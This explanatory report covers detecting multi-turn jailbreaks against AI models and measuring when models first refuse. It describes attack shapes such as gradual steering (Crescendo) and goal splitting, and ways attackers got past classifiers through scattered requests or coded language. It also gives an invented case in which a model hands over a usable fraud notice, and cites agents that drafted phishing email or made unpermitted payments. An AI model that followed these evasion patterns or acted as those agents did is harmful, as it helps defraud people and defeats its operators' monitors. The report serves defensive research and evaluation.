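# Detecting harmful intent that escalates over the turns of a conversation with an AI model

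## Attacks spread over several turns, and the points at which they can be stopped

AI companies train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as directions for making a weapon or the text of a fraudulent message. This training works best when a request states its purpose openly. Some people therefore spread the request over a conversation, asking a series of questions that look ordinary, or nearly so, and combining the answers into the harmful result. Researchers call this a multi-turn attack or multi-turn jailbreak, where a jailbreak is any attempt to get past a model's safeguards. Many people with honest reasons ask the same kinds of questions in the same order, so a safeguard that cuts off every suspicious-looking conversation will block them too.

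*Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a proposal for a layered defence, cites tests on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In those tests, human testers who worked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that single-message attacks beat less than 10% of the time. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing defences as typically built for single-turn attacks.

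A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The definition includes the reply because the danger depends on both what the user asks and what the model provides. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts turns this way, but *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) counts each message as a turn. The median of 8 turns in its test set is therefore about four exchanges. An alarm "at turn 6" can mean the third exchange in one study and the sixth in another.

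### Where a conversation can be stopped

Within each turn, an operator has three chances to stop harm. The first is to have a separate classifier check the user's message before it reaches the model. If the classifier labels the message unsafe, the model never runs. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such safeguards, lists the saved computing as an advantage. However, the classifier must decide before there is a reply to examine. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for user messages (a ready-made classifier that labels text safe or unsafe), points out that topics such as cyber abuse or self-harm each include both harmful and legitimate requests, so the classifier has to learn to tell them apart and cannot just block the whole topic.

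If the message passes, the model itself may refuse. Such refusals come from safety training, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls brittle. They have one advantage over a check on a single message, because the model writes its reply with the earlier conversation in its context.

The last point at which an attack can be stopped is the model's reply, which can be checked before the user sees it. Shen and colleagues argue for checking replies because the same series of questions can stay safe if the model answers in general terms but become dangerous if the model supplies the missing details. A check on the user's messages alone cannot tell these cases apart. The check can also run while the model is still writing. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that produces a verdict at every token (a word or piece of a word), so an operator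 could cut a reply off halfway.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past an earlier system, which checked messages and replies separately, by scattering a request through innocent text or by having the model answer in coded language. The team replaced the message check with one that also reads the reply in the context of the conversation. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in about 226,000 on the new one. The new rate is about half the old, but this comparison is imprecise because testers found only two weaknesses in the new system.

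In *THRD* (2026), another proposed defence, the check on each reply runs after the user has received it and only affects the next turn. The rationale is that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a harm. That is plausible for most turns of a slow attack, but it is wrong for the turn that completes the harm, when the check runs too late to block the reply.

Both checks are monitors, systems separate from the model that read the conversation and can flag or block it. Wang and colleagues describe how the operator replaces a blocked reply with a stock apology, which can look identical to a refusal by the model. A researcher who counts refusals on a commercial service may therefore be counting blocks by a monitor.

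### Four shapes of attempt

Hu and colleagues sorted the 48,339 jailbreak conversations in their training data by strategy. Four of their categories differ in whether any single message looks harmful, which affects when an attack can be stopped.

In open escalation, the first request is already harmful, though perhaps vague, and each later one is more specific. A check on single messages could therefore detect harm from the first turn.

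Gradual steering begins with harmless messages and drifts toward harmful content. Hu and colleagues note that the point of transition is hard to identify. The later messages may or may not look harmful when read alone. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, a well-known attack of this type, as a sequence in which no single turn looks unsafe, because the harmful content arrives only after the conversation has built enough shared context.

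Some users ask again after a refusal, with a new justification or a new wording. Every version contains the harmful request, so each message usually looks harmful on its own, although rewording can soften it. Asking repeatedly works because refusal is partly a matter of chance. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and 20 attempts, that is about 18%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test with 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. Judged by manual reading, at least one attempt succeeded for about 42% of the goals, a figure the paper treats as informal. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the risk within one conversation, because earlier refusals stay in the model's context and the attempts are therefore not independent.

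The hardest attack to detect is one in which the user splits a harmful aim into parts, asks for each separately and combines the answers. No single message looks harmful, and if the user puts the parts in separate conversations, no single conversation does either. Pramod and colleagues count a case as this kind of attack only if the parts together achieve the aim and no part achieves it alone. The 582 harmful examples they used had between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

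Real attempts mix these shapes. The four make up only about 45% of the conversations that Hu and colleagues collected. Half of the collection is requests in a respectable disguise, such as a claimed profession or fiction, which a user can combine with any of the four. These proportions reflect how the team assembled its data and are weak evidence of what attackers do most often. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 multi-turn methods and reached a more general conclusion, that the way an attacker arranges the request determines how much of the interaction a defender has to read before the intent shows.

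### One conversation and its harmless twin

In an invented example of gradual steering, one user wants a fake bank notice to send to strangers, and another is preparing a leaflet to protect older relatives from such notices. Users like the second are not rare. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a report on fraud networks the company had banned, estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than they use it for scams. The fraud networks mostly used ChatGPT for plain tasks such as writing and translating messages.

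Both users ask the same first five questions and get the same answers. The service's monitor flags conversations for later review but does not block them, so the first conversation continues to its end.

| Turn | User planning a fraud | User writing a leaflet | Event in the first conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How banks warn customers about fraud | Same question | |
| 2 | Which frauds are most common | Same question | |
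| 3 | How a fake notice differs from a real one | Same question | |
| 4 | Why people act on urgent messages | Same question | |
| 5 | What fake notices usually ask for | Same question | The monitor raises its first alarm |
| 6 | A complete sample notice, supposedly for training | A checklist for relatives | The reply contains a notice ready to send |
| 7 | A version openly meant to deceive customers | A shorter checklist | The model refuses for the first time |

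The first-alarm turn is the first turn at which a monitor flags or blocks the conversation, here turn 5. In practice, the monitor computes a score for the conversation so far and compares it with a threshold. If *s*ₜ is the score after turn *t* and τ is the threshold, the first-alarm turn is the smallest *t* for which *s*ₜ ≥ τ, or infinity by convention if the score never reaches the threshold. Hu and colleagues and Pramod and colleagues apply the same rule to single messages.

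The harm-enabling turn is the first turn whose reply, if delivered, would give the user enough to carry out the harm. In the example, it is turn 6. Shen and colleagues, who give a formal version of this definition, stress that the harm-enabling turn depends on the model's reply. If the model had answered turn 6 with general advice on training staff, the harm-enabling turn would have come later or not at all.

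The first-refusal turn is the first turn at which the model itself declines, which is turn 7 in this example. This refusal comes too late to protect anyone, because the user already got a usable notice at turn 6.

The alarm at turn 5 came in time, but the leaflet writer set it off too. The two conversations are identical up to that point, so a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot tell them apart, however well it reasons. For instance, *TRACE* (2026) describes a defence that weighs an innocent reading of the user's intent against a hostile one. After five identical turns, this defence must reach the same result for both users. A check on the reply at turn 6, before delivery, could have stopped the fraud without blocking the leaflet.

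The point at which an attempt "succeeds" is a fourth event, easily confused with the other three. Researchers usually have a judge, often another AI model, decide whether an attempt has succeeded by comparing the model's output with the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues insist on keeping the judge separate from the monitor, since the judge measures results in an experiment and the monitor is what a live service can use. Their results can differ from each other and from whether the model refused. A judge that looked only at the final reply of the bank conversation would record a failed attack, because that reply is a refusal.

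Once the model can act, the point at which harm begins is also debatable. Pramod and colleagues study agents, which are models that use software tools. They describe one that drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and moves to send the stolen data to the attacker only at message 67. They label a stretch of messages as the right time for an alarm, whereas Shen and colleagues label a single turn.

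### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

To compare monitors, researchers run them on conversations they have already labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose a monitor gives four harmful conversations scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones scores of 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. An operator who flags every score of 5 or more catches three of the four harmful conversations, so recall, the share of harmful conversations flagged, is 75%. The operator also flags one of the five harmless conversations, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations flagged, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 8 reduces the false-positive rate to zero and recall to 50%.

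The same monitor can also have different recall on different datasets because they label jailbreaks differently. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets label every attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only the attempts that drew harmful content from the model.

On their test set, their detector had a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. It missed about 460 of 5,856 jailbreak conversations and wrongly flagged about 230 of 8,182 safe ones. More than four in ten conversations in that set were attacks. On a service where nearly everyone is harmless, the same false-positive rate would produce about 2,800 wrong flags in every 100,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or 50 in 100,000, although it looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

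AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine conversations above form 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful conversation scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

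Detectors with similarly high AUROCs can perform very differently in use. Hu and colleagues tested two versions of their detector, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.960. At the same threshold, one caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and the other 75.6%. AUROC also doesn't measure how early a detector raises an alarm when researchers compute it over finished conversations. Pramod and colleagues found monitors that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on split goals but timed their first alarm poorly.

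The choice of harmless conversations matters just as much. The leaflet writer is a hard negative, a harmless conversation chosen because it resembles a harmful one. Shen and colleagues built 8,000 such dialogues using the technical vocabulary of their 8,000 harmful ones, so that a monitor could not separate the two sets by jargon alone. If a test consisted entirely of pairs like the two bank conversations, cut off after turn 5, every pair would be a tie for any monitor that reads only the conversation. A tie counts as half a win, so the monitor's AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

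## When the first refusal comes and what it says about the attack

In the bank example, the model first refused at turn 7, one turn after it had written a usable notice. A late refusal can mean that the user worked up to the request slowly, as happened here, or that the model is permissive and might have taken just as long to refuse a user who was open about the fraud from the start. Researchers cannot tell from a single conversation which explanation is right. They need to know how often the model refuses at each turn over many conversations, including those in which it never refuses.

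### The refusal hazard

The refusal hazard at turn *t* is *h*ₜ = *r*ₜ / *n*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the number of conversations in which the model first refuses at turn *t*, and *n*ₜ is the number still running at that turn without an earlier refusal. A conversation leaves the count when the model refuses or the attacker gets the harmful content, so if *k*ₜ attempts succeed at turn *t*, then *n*ₜ₊₁ = *n*ₜ − *r*ₜ − *k*ₜ. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run.

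Take 100 invented attempts with a limit of five turns each.

| Turn | Still running without a refusal | First refusals | Successes without a refusal | Refusal hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 10% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 10% |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 20% |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The last 10 attempts reach the limit with neither a refusal nor a success.

The number of refusals falls from 20 to 3 because fewer conversations are left to refuse, not because the model becomes less careful as a conversation goes on. The hazard, which is the share of remaining conversations refused at each turn, drops by half after the first turn but is back at 20% by turn 4. The late hazards are less certain. With 3 refusals in 15 conversations, the true rate at turn 5 could easily be anywhere from about 7% to 45%.

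Among the 43 attempts that the model refused, the first refusal came at turn 2.2 on average. The mean excludes the other 57 attempts because they had no refusal.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a different event, the attacker's first success. It tests AI agents against a simulated attacker that tries up to ten plans, each with up to ten turns, and it measures time in plans instead of turns. Its summary number avoids the weakness of the mean by adding up the share of goals that the attacker has achieved by the end of each plan. The same sum works for refusals. In the invented case, the model has refused 20, 28, 34, 40 and 43% of the attempts by turns 1 to 5, which adds up to 1.65. This number uses all 100 attempts, and it rises when the model refuses more often or sooner.

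### What distorts published turn counts

The turn limit alone can change the average turn of first refusal. With a limit of three turns, the same 100 attempts would produce 34 first refusals at a mean of turn 1.6, so the model would seem quicker to refuse even though it had behaved identically. The hazards at turns 1 to 3 would be the same under either limit, which is a good reason to report them.

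An average number of rounds can also include conversations that ended only because they reached the round limit. *ADVERSA* (2026), a test with only 15 conversations, gives a mean of 6.4 rounds for its five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the five ended with a success in round 1. If the other three ran to a limit of ten rounds, the mean would be 6.4, although no conversation lasted close to six rounds.

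Some measures of harm are defined so that they cannot fall as the turn limit rises. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) ran 6,300 conversations of at most five to seven turns with seven models that are now old, and reported that harm increases steadily with length. They counted a conversation as harmful if it contained at least one harmful turn. Under that rule, adding turns can make a harmless conversation harmful but never the reverse, so part of the increase may come from the counting.

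Many tests, including Talokar and colleagues', stop at the first success, so they don't record refusals that might have followed. Such a test would have ended the bank conversation at turn 6 and recorded no refusal. In the invented case, if the 47 successful conversations had continued with the same hazard of refusal at each turn as the rest, the share refused by turn 5 would have been 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 59%, instead of 43%. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that has just supplied harmful content may respond differently to the next request than one that has not.

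Attack software can distort the record further by deleting refused turns. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can retry a turn or return to an earlier point in the conversation. In three of the five attack methods it compares, refusals guide that choice. If the software saves only the version the model answered, the transcript contains no refusal. Suppose it retried the 20 invented conversations refused at turn 1 and got an answer in half of them. A researcher with the saved transcripts would count 10 refusals at turn 1 and calculate a hazard of 10%, half the true figure. The service's operator still receives every request, so its logs are a better source than the attacker's transcripts.

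In automated tests the attacker is usually an AI model, and it sometimes refuses to attack. *ADVERSA* lost three attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro to such refusals. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of safety in medical conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the attacker in one condition and refused that role in 8% of conversations at turn 2 and 54% at turn 4. The target model therefore received far fewer real attacks in the late turns of that condition, so its results there mean little.

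Researchers also disagree on what counts as a refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, sorts replies into five kinds: refused, pivoted, answered, clarification and incoherent. In a pivot, the model presumably offers something other than what the user asked for. When the request is harmful, both a refusal and a pivot count as a pass. Counting pivots as refusals can move the turn of the first refusal earlier but never later.

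*MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, separates direct from indirect refusals. However, it labels each run by its most compliant reply, so a run with two refusals followed by full compliance counts as compliance. Talokar and colleagues use an AI judge to detect refusals, and in one of their examples the judge counts a model's statement that its tools cannot analyze audio as a refusal. When human annotators checked the judge on 570 samples, it had detected 93% of the refusals. If the judge misses the first refusal in a conversation, the first refusal is recorded too late or not at all.

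### What researchers have measured instead

A literature search found no study that reports how often the first refusal comes at each turn, only indirect measures. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined refusals in the first two turns of five-turn attack attempts. Attempts could recover from these early refusals against one target model but rarely did against another.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the conversations that end in a refusal. Across eight models, this rate differed from the refusal rate for single requests by 6.3 percentage points on average, and was higher for four models and lower for four. The two tests were built separately, and the paper treats the comparison only as a rough check. The rate also doesn't show when the first refusal came, since a model that refused at the end may already have refused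 several times.

*MUSE* reports the turn at which the model first fully complies. For Crescendo, the gradual attack described earlier, the mean was between 5.8 and 7.0 turns, depending on the model. These means leave out failed runs, much as the 2.2 in the invented case left out successful ones, and the paper warns against taking them as the speed of attacks in general.

### Reading the attack from the timing

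The four types of attempt are likely to produce different patterns of refusals. The model will probably refuse early if a user states a harmful aim openly, and late if the user steers toward it gradually. It may never refuse a user who splits the goal into parts, and it will refuse several times if a user keeps asking after being turned down.

All these expectations depend on how strict the model is. Suppose, as a simplification, that each message has a level of visible harm from 0 to 10, and each model refuses once a message reaches that model's limit.

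| Attempt | Visible harm at turns 1 to 5 | First refusal, strict model (limit 3) | First refusal, moderate model (limit 6) | First refusal, permissive model (limit 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open escalation | 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | Turn 1 | Turn 1 | Turn 4 |
| Gradual steering | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | None |
| Split goal | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | None | None | None |

A first refusal at turn 4 could mean gradual steering against the moderate model or open escalation against the permissive one. An analyst can tell these apart by the turn number only if they know how the model normally behaves.

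*MultiTurnPSB* gives an example of this dependence, although it measures unsafe replies, not refusals. The same attacker model attacked two targets. At turn 1, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies in 34.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. At turn 4, the figures were 78.8% and 4.1%. Claude's replies explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of cases at turn 1 and 38.8% at turn 4. The later messages probably differed between the targets, because the attacker was responding to different replies, but the target clearly affected the outcome.

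The operator's instructions to the model also matter. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can be talked into payments it has no permission to make. At one level of the test, the agent is instructed to use the payment tool, and 51.6% of the 3,408 multi-turn outcomes at that level were payments made on the first turn. An early success at that level results from the agent's instructions and is little evidence of the attacker's skill.

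An early refusal is fair evidence that the opening message looked harmful but weaker evidence that the user meant harm. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Suppose the same rates apply to 10,000 opening messages, 100 of them harmful. The model would refuse or pivot on about 89 harmful requests, but it would also fail to comply with about 1,830 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the requests it didn't comply with would be harmful. That share should be higher on a live service, because harmless requests in a safety test probably look more suspicious than ordinary ones, but it would still be a mistake to treat each early refusal as a caught attacker.

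An early refusal also doesn't show how the rest of the conversation will go. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studied conversations in which users explain their purpose after a request that sounds harmful. In one of its conditions, conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores, between 3.0 and 3.3, regardless of how safe the first reply was. The paper concludes that the strength of the first refusal is a poor guide to the safety of the conversation. But in its statistical model, a safer first reply does predict a safer conversation, so "poor" may be too strong.

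A late first refusal is consistent with gradual steering, but it can also happen by chance. If a model that has not yet refused has a 10% chance of refusing at each turn, 73% of conversations will get past turn 3 without a refusal, whatever the user is doing. A model that refuses late may also have registered the harm several turns earlier. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined models' internal activity during multi-turn attacks and found that the signals for harmfulness and for refusal are partly distinct. The harmfulness signal was easier to detect in most settings, and detection generally improved toward the end of the conversation. The paper does not directly test whether the harmfulness signal appears before the model refuses, but if it does, a monitor that reads this signal could raise an alarm before the first refusal.

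A conversation with no refusal is the least informative case. A split goal is expected to produce no refusals, but 57 of the 100 invented attempts also had none, because they succeeded first or ran out of turns. Most harmless conversations have none either. An operator looking for split goals therefore needs other evidence, such as how the pieces fit together.

Repeated refusals are more informative than a single one because they show that the user continued after the model declined. The operator still has to read what the user asked next. An honest user may repeat a question after explaining its purpose, and the model may keep refusing even after the request has become harmless. A refusal also gives an attacker feedback about what to change. Several refusals of essentially the same request indicate persistence, whatever the reason.

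The timing of the first refusal is more useful if an operator measures how likely its own model is to refuse known types of request at each turn, given no earlier refusal. If the model refuses openly harmful requests 90% of the time at each turn, and each decision is independent, an open attempt gets through three turns without a refusal about once in 1,000 conversations. A first refusal at turn 4 would then be strong evidence against an open attempt. If the model refuses such requests only 30% of the time, an open attempt gets that far in about one in three conversations, and the same refusal would be nearly useless as evidence.

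### Single messages and several turns compared

Models differ widely in how well they resist single prompts and multi-turn attacks. In May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models. Cisco sells security products and benefits if customers believe that models need outside protection. Its team sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

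| Model | Success with a single message | Success over several turns | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
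| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

All three Amazon models resisted attacks better over several turns than in single messages. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, although more than a third of single prompts had succeeded against it. The single-message results alone would rank it far below GPT-5.4, which did worse over several turns. Settings also made a large difference. When Cisco switched on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the model's multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%.

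The two columns are hard to compare because Cisco calculated the multi-turn rate per attack, with about 4.8 attacks in each conversation, and Conley and Chang do not explain how an attack relates to a turn. If each attack was an independent try within a conversation, Nova Lite's rate of 28.87% would mean that about 80% of conversations contained at least one success, well above its single-message rate. The same calculation gives about 33% for Nova 2 Lite, almost exactly its single-message rate. The Amazon models' advantage would then disappear. Tries within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are not estimates of the real rates, but they show how much the comparison depends on whether success is counted per attack or per conversation.

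Cisco's report also does not say whether the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks had the same goals. Cisco chose prompts partly for their difficulty, and it tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add. The figures show that a ranking of models on single messages can fail to hold over several turns, but they don't measure how often attackers would succeed against a particular company's service.

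The best-known human data are older and come from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a collection by Scale, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks with 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 prompts each. The same study reported the success rate of more than 70% for human testers mentioned earlier. Because the collection consists of jailbreaks, the average of 5.4 covers only attempts that worked. It doesn't show how long failed attempts lasted or when the models first refused. The defences the study tested are also now more than two years old.

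### Whether extra turns are mostly extra tries

Attacks may succeed more often over several turns simply because each turn is another chance, with the earlier conversation contributing little. If a single request has a 10% chance of success, the earlier formula for repeated requests gives a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds. An attack that reaches 65% over ten turns would be no better than asking once in each of ten new conversations.

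Repeated independent tries could explain several of Cisco's results. Ten tries at GPT-5.4's single-message rate would give about its multi-turn rate, and Gemini 3 Pro would need about seven. Both are plausible lengths for a conversation. Repeated tries cannot explain the Amazon results, because extra tries at the same goal can only raise the chance of at least one success. Something else must have lowered those rates, such as different goals, the way Cisco counted, or the models becoming more cautious as the conversations continued.

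*SEMA-Auto* (2026), a study of automated attacks, accounts for this problem by scoring only the last turn, so that every attack has one chance. It argues that researchers who count a success at any of *N* turns should compare the result with a single-message attacker who gets *N* attempts. A multi-turn attack that does worse than this has gained nothing from the conversation. Scoring only the last turn is fair for comparing attacks but unsuitable for estimating harm, since it would count the bank conversation as a failed attack.

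More turns also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *SEMA-Auto* took conversations that one attack tool had stopped because its judge declared success, and ran the same judge again on the same replies. Only 92% met the judge's standard for success the second time. A test that stops at the first declared success will therefore count some false successes.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct support for the extra-tries explanation. They compared five attack methods on 159 harmful goals while holding the number of turns, retries and sampled plans fixed. Some methods lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed substantially. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed plan could work about as well as using software that designed varied plans. One result in *MultiTurnPSB* also supports this explanation. At turn 2, 238 of the 466 attack messages only restated the request in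 general terms, and they still drew unsafe replies from GPT-4.1-mini.

But the number of tries explains only part of an attack's success. When Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same budget and judges, most of the remaining variation in success came from how each method wrote its messages. Talokar and colleagues found that an attack designed for chat models did worse against agents than single prompts did, even with five plans per goal. Against GPT-5.1, it reached a harm score of 5.0, compared with 24.3 for single prompts. Their own attack reached 29.7 with five plans and 34.1 with ten, so doubling the plans added relatively little.

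The turn-by-turn figures in *MultiTurnPSB* are also hard to reconcile with independent tries. If each turn had the same chance of success, the share of unsafe replies would stay close to its starting level. Instead, it more than doubled for GPT-4.1-mini and fell almost to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These must be rates for each turn, since a running total could not fall. Mistaking them for running totals would reverse the conclusion, because four independent tries at GPT-4.1-mini's first-turn rate would produce a running total of 82%, close to the 78.8% that the study reports for turn 4 alone.

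*APort Vault* lets us check whether extra turns are only extra tries, because *N* independent tries can multiply the chance of success by at most *N*. In its harder levels, attacks that relied on forged payment data succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases. It would take about a hundred or more independent tries to explain that increase, so the earlier conversation must have mattered. For attackers who claimed authority, successes rose from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666, which three tries could produce. Other categories hardly changed. The large effect came from one technique in one cluster of sessions, and the test counts payments, not refusals. The results suggest that extra turns can be just extra tries for one kind of attack but help another in some further way, and that averaging over all attacks hides this difference.

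The figure of 65% also assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of the goal or what came before. But some goals are harder than others. If half of them succeed 20% of the time per try and the other half never do, the average chance on the first try is still 10%, but ten tries succeed for only about 45% of goals. Earlier refusals may also matter. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) tried to get a model to accept false facts, in up to eight separate conversations for each of 50 subjects. The model could not see its earlier replies, and even the simplest attacker succeeded for 96% of subjects. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of "refusal inertia", the tendency of a model to keep refusing when it can see its earlier refusals. Results from separate conversations alone cannot show how strong that tendency is, and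 accepting false facts is different from giving harmful help. If the tendency exists for harmful requests too, ten turns in one conversation would help an attacker less than ten separate conversations.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give an attacker the same goals, target model and number of replies under two conditions. All ten replies would come from a single conversation in one condition and from ten separate conversations in the other. The researchers would use the same judge in both conditions and count a success at any reply. Equal success rates would support the extra-tries explanation, while a clearly higher rate for the single conversation would show that the build-up matters. A third condition, in which the attacker sends only the final request, would show whether that request needed the earlier turns.

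Even without a new experiment, researchers could learn more from complete records of tests that continued after a refusal, provided the records included every refused or deleted turn. They could then calculate the hazard at each turn, which is the chance that an attack succeeds at that turn if it hasn't succeeded before. If tries are independent and each goal has a fixed chance of success on each try, the hazard stays level or falls, because the easy goals succeed first and leave the hard ones. A rising hazard would therefore be evidence that the attacker was gaining something from the conversation itself. A falling hazard would be harder to interpret, because the model might also be growing more cautious, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done.

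## How much the opening turns give away

A monitor could stop a slow attack before it does harm if the opening turns already differed from those of a harmless conversation. In the bank example, both users opened with the same five questions. Real attackers may be easier to distinguish from curious users. They might, for instance, narrow the topic faster, and a monitor could detect this while each message still looked innocent.

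### A conversation as a path

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) looked for such patterns in how a conversation moves from one message to the next. It tried two ways of turning each message into a point with up to 4,096 coordinates. The lexical version counts the words in a message and gives more weight to rare ones. The semantic version uses an AI model that places messages with similar meanings close together. Joining the points in order gives a path, with two points per turn, one for the user's message and one for the reply.

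For a conversation whose path runs through points *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the path length is *L* = Σ‖*v*ᵢ₊₁ − *v*ᵢ‖, the sum of the distances between consecutive points. The drift is *D* = ‖*v*ₙ − *v*₁‖, the straight-line distance from the first point to the last. In two dimensions, a conversation that goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and on to (6, 8) has a path length and drift of 10. One that goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and back has the same path length but a drift of 0.

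Other features describe timing. One records whether unusually low values of a coordinate come early or late in the conversation, and another records the longest run of steps in which a coordinate never rises. Ozmen and Majumdar computed the features for the whole conversation, for the user's messages alone and for the replies alone. They gave these features to two simple classifiers. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the features, and gradient boosting combines many small decision trees.

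The conversations came from software that ran Crescendo attacks on four openly available models. An attacker model had up to eight turns per attempt and could take back and retry an unsuccessful exchange twice. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 and ended the attempt as a success once a score passed 0.8. Of the 7,525 attempts, 69.6% succeeded, with rates from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B. The saved conversations omit the exchanges the attacker took back, so the classifiers' input didn't include those refusals.

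### A near-perfect score from length alone

On the full conversations, the classifiers separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991. Almost all of this separation came from conversation length. Every failed attempt ran to the eight-turn limit, because the software stopped early only when an attempt succeeded, while successful attempts ended after 3.3 turns on average. The number of turns alone therefore separates the two groups, except for successes that took all eight turns. If about 2% of successes did so, the turn count alone would have an AUROC of 0.99. The score hardly changed when Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the features, because path length also grows with every message and gave the classifiers the same information.

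A live monitor cannot use conversation length as a signal. The successful conversations in the test were short because they ended when the judge declared success, and at turn 3 of a live conversation no one knows whether it will end there. A rule that treated short conversations as dangerous would also flag much ordinary traffic.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounts for 95.1% of the difference between the two groups. They convert each AUROC into a separation *d*′, the distance between the group averages in standard deviations, using AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC of 0.991 gives a separation of 3.35, and their best result with length held fixed, 0.700, gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared separations add, so the share due to length is (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35² = 95.1%.

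That figure is approximate because the calculation assumes that both groups vary equally around their averages, but every failed attempt has exactly eight turns. The two AUROCs also come from different sets of conversations. Length is still clearly the dominant factor, as the result with the turn count removed showed.

Ozmen and Majumdar advise researchers to report results with and without equalizing conversation lengths. This advice also applies to other studies of detection, such as one by Hu and colleagues, who examined how much weight their detector gave to each message in 500 attacks and 500 safe conversations. In one part of the detector, the average weight on the fourteenth message was 2.7 times as high for attacks as for safe conversations. In another part, the ratio reached 16 at the twenty-first message. Hu and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to recognize escalation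 in later messages. But the detector can give weight to a fourteenth message only in conversations that have one. If the averages included shorter conversations, a larger share of long conversations among the attacks would also raise the ratio.

### Six turns, then two

To remove the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, and 21.9% of them were successes. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and on how they turned messages into points. The best combination caught 68% of the successes, but only 32% of the conversations it flagged were successes. In 1,000 such attempts, it would flag about 149 of the 219 successes and 313 of the 781 failures.

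They then removed turns from the end and retrained the classifiers on what was left. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, on the same shortened conversations.

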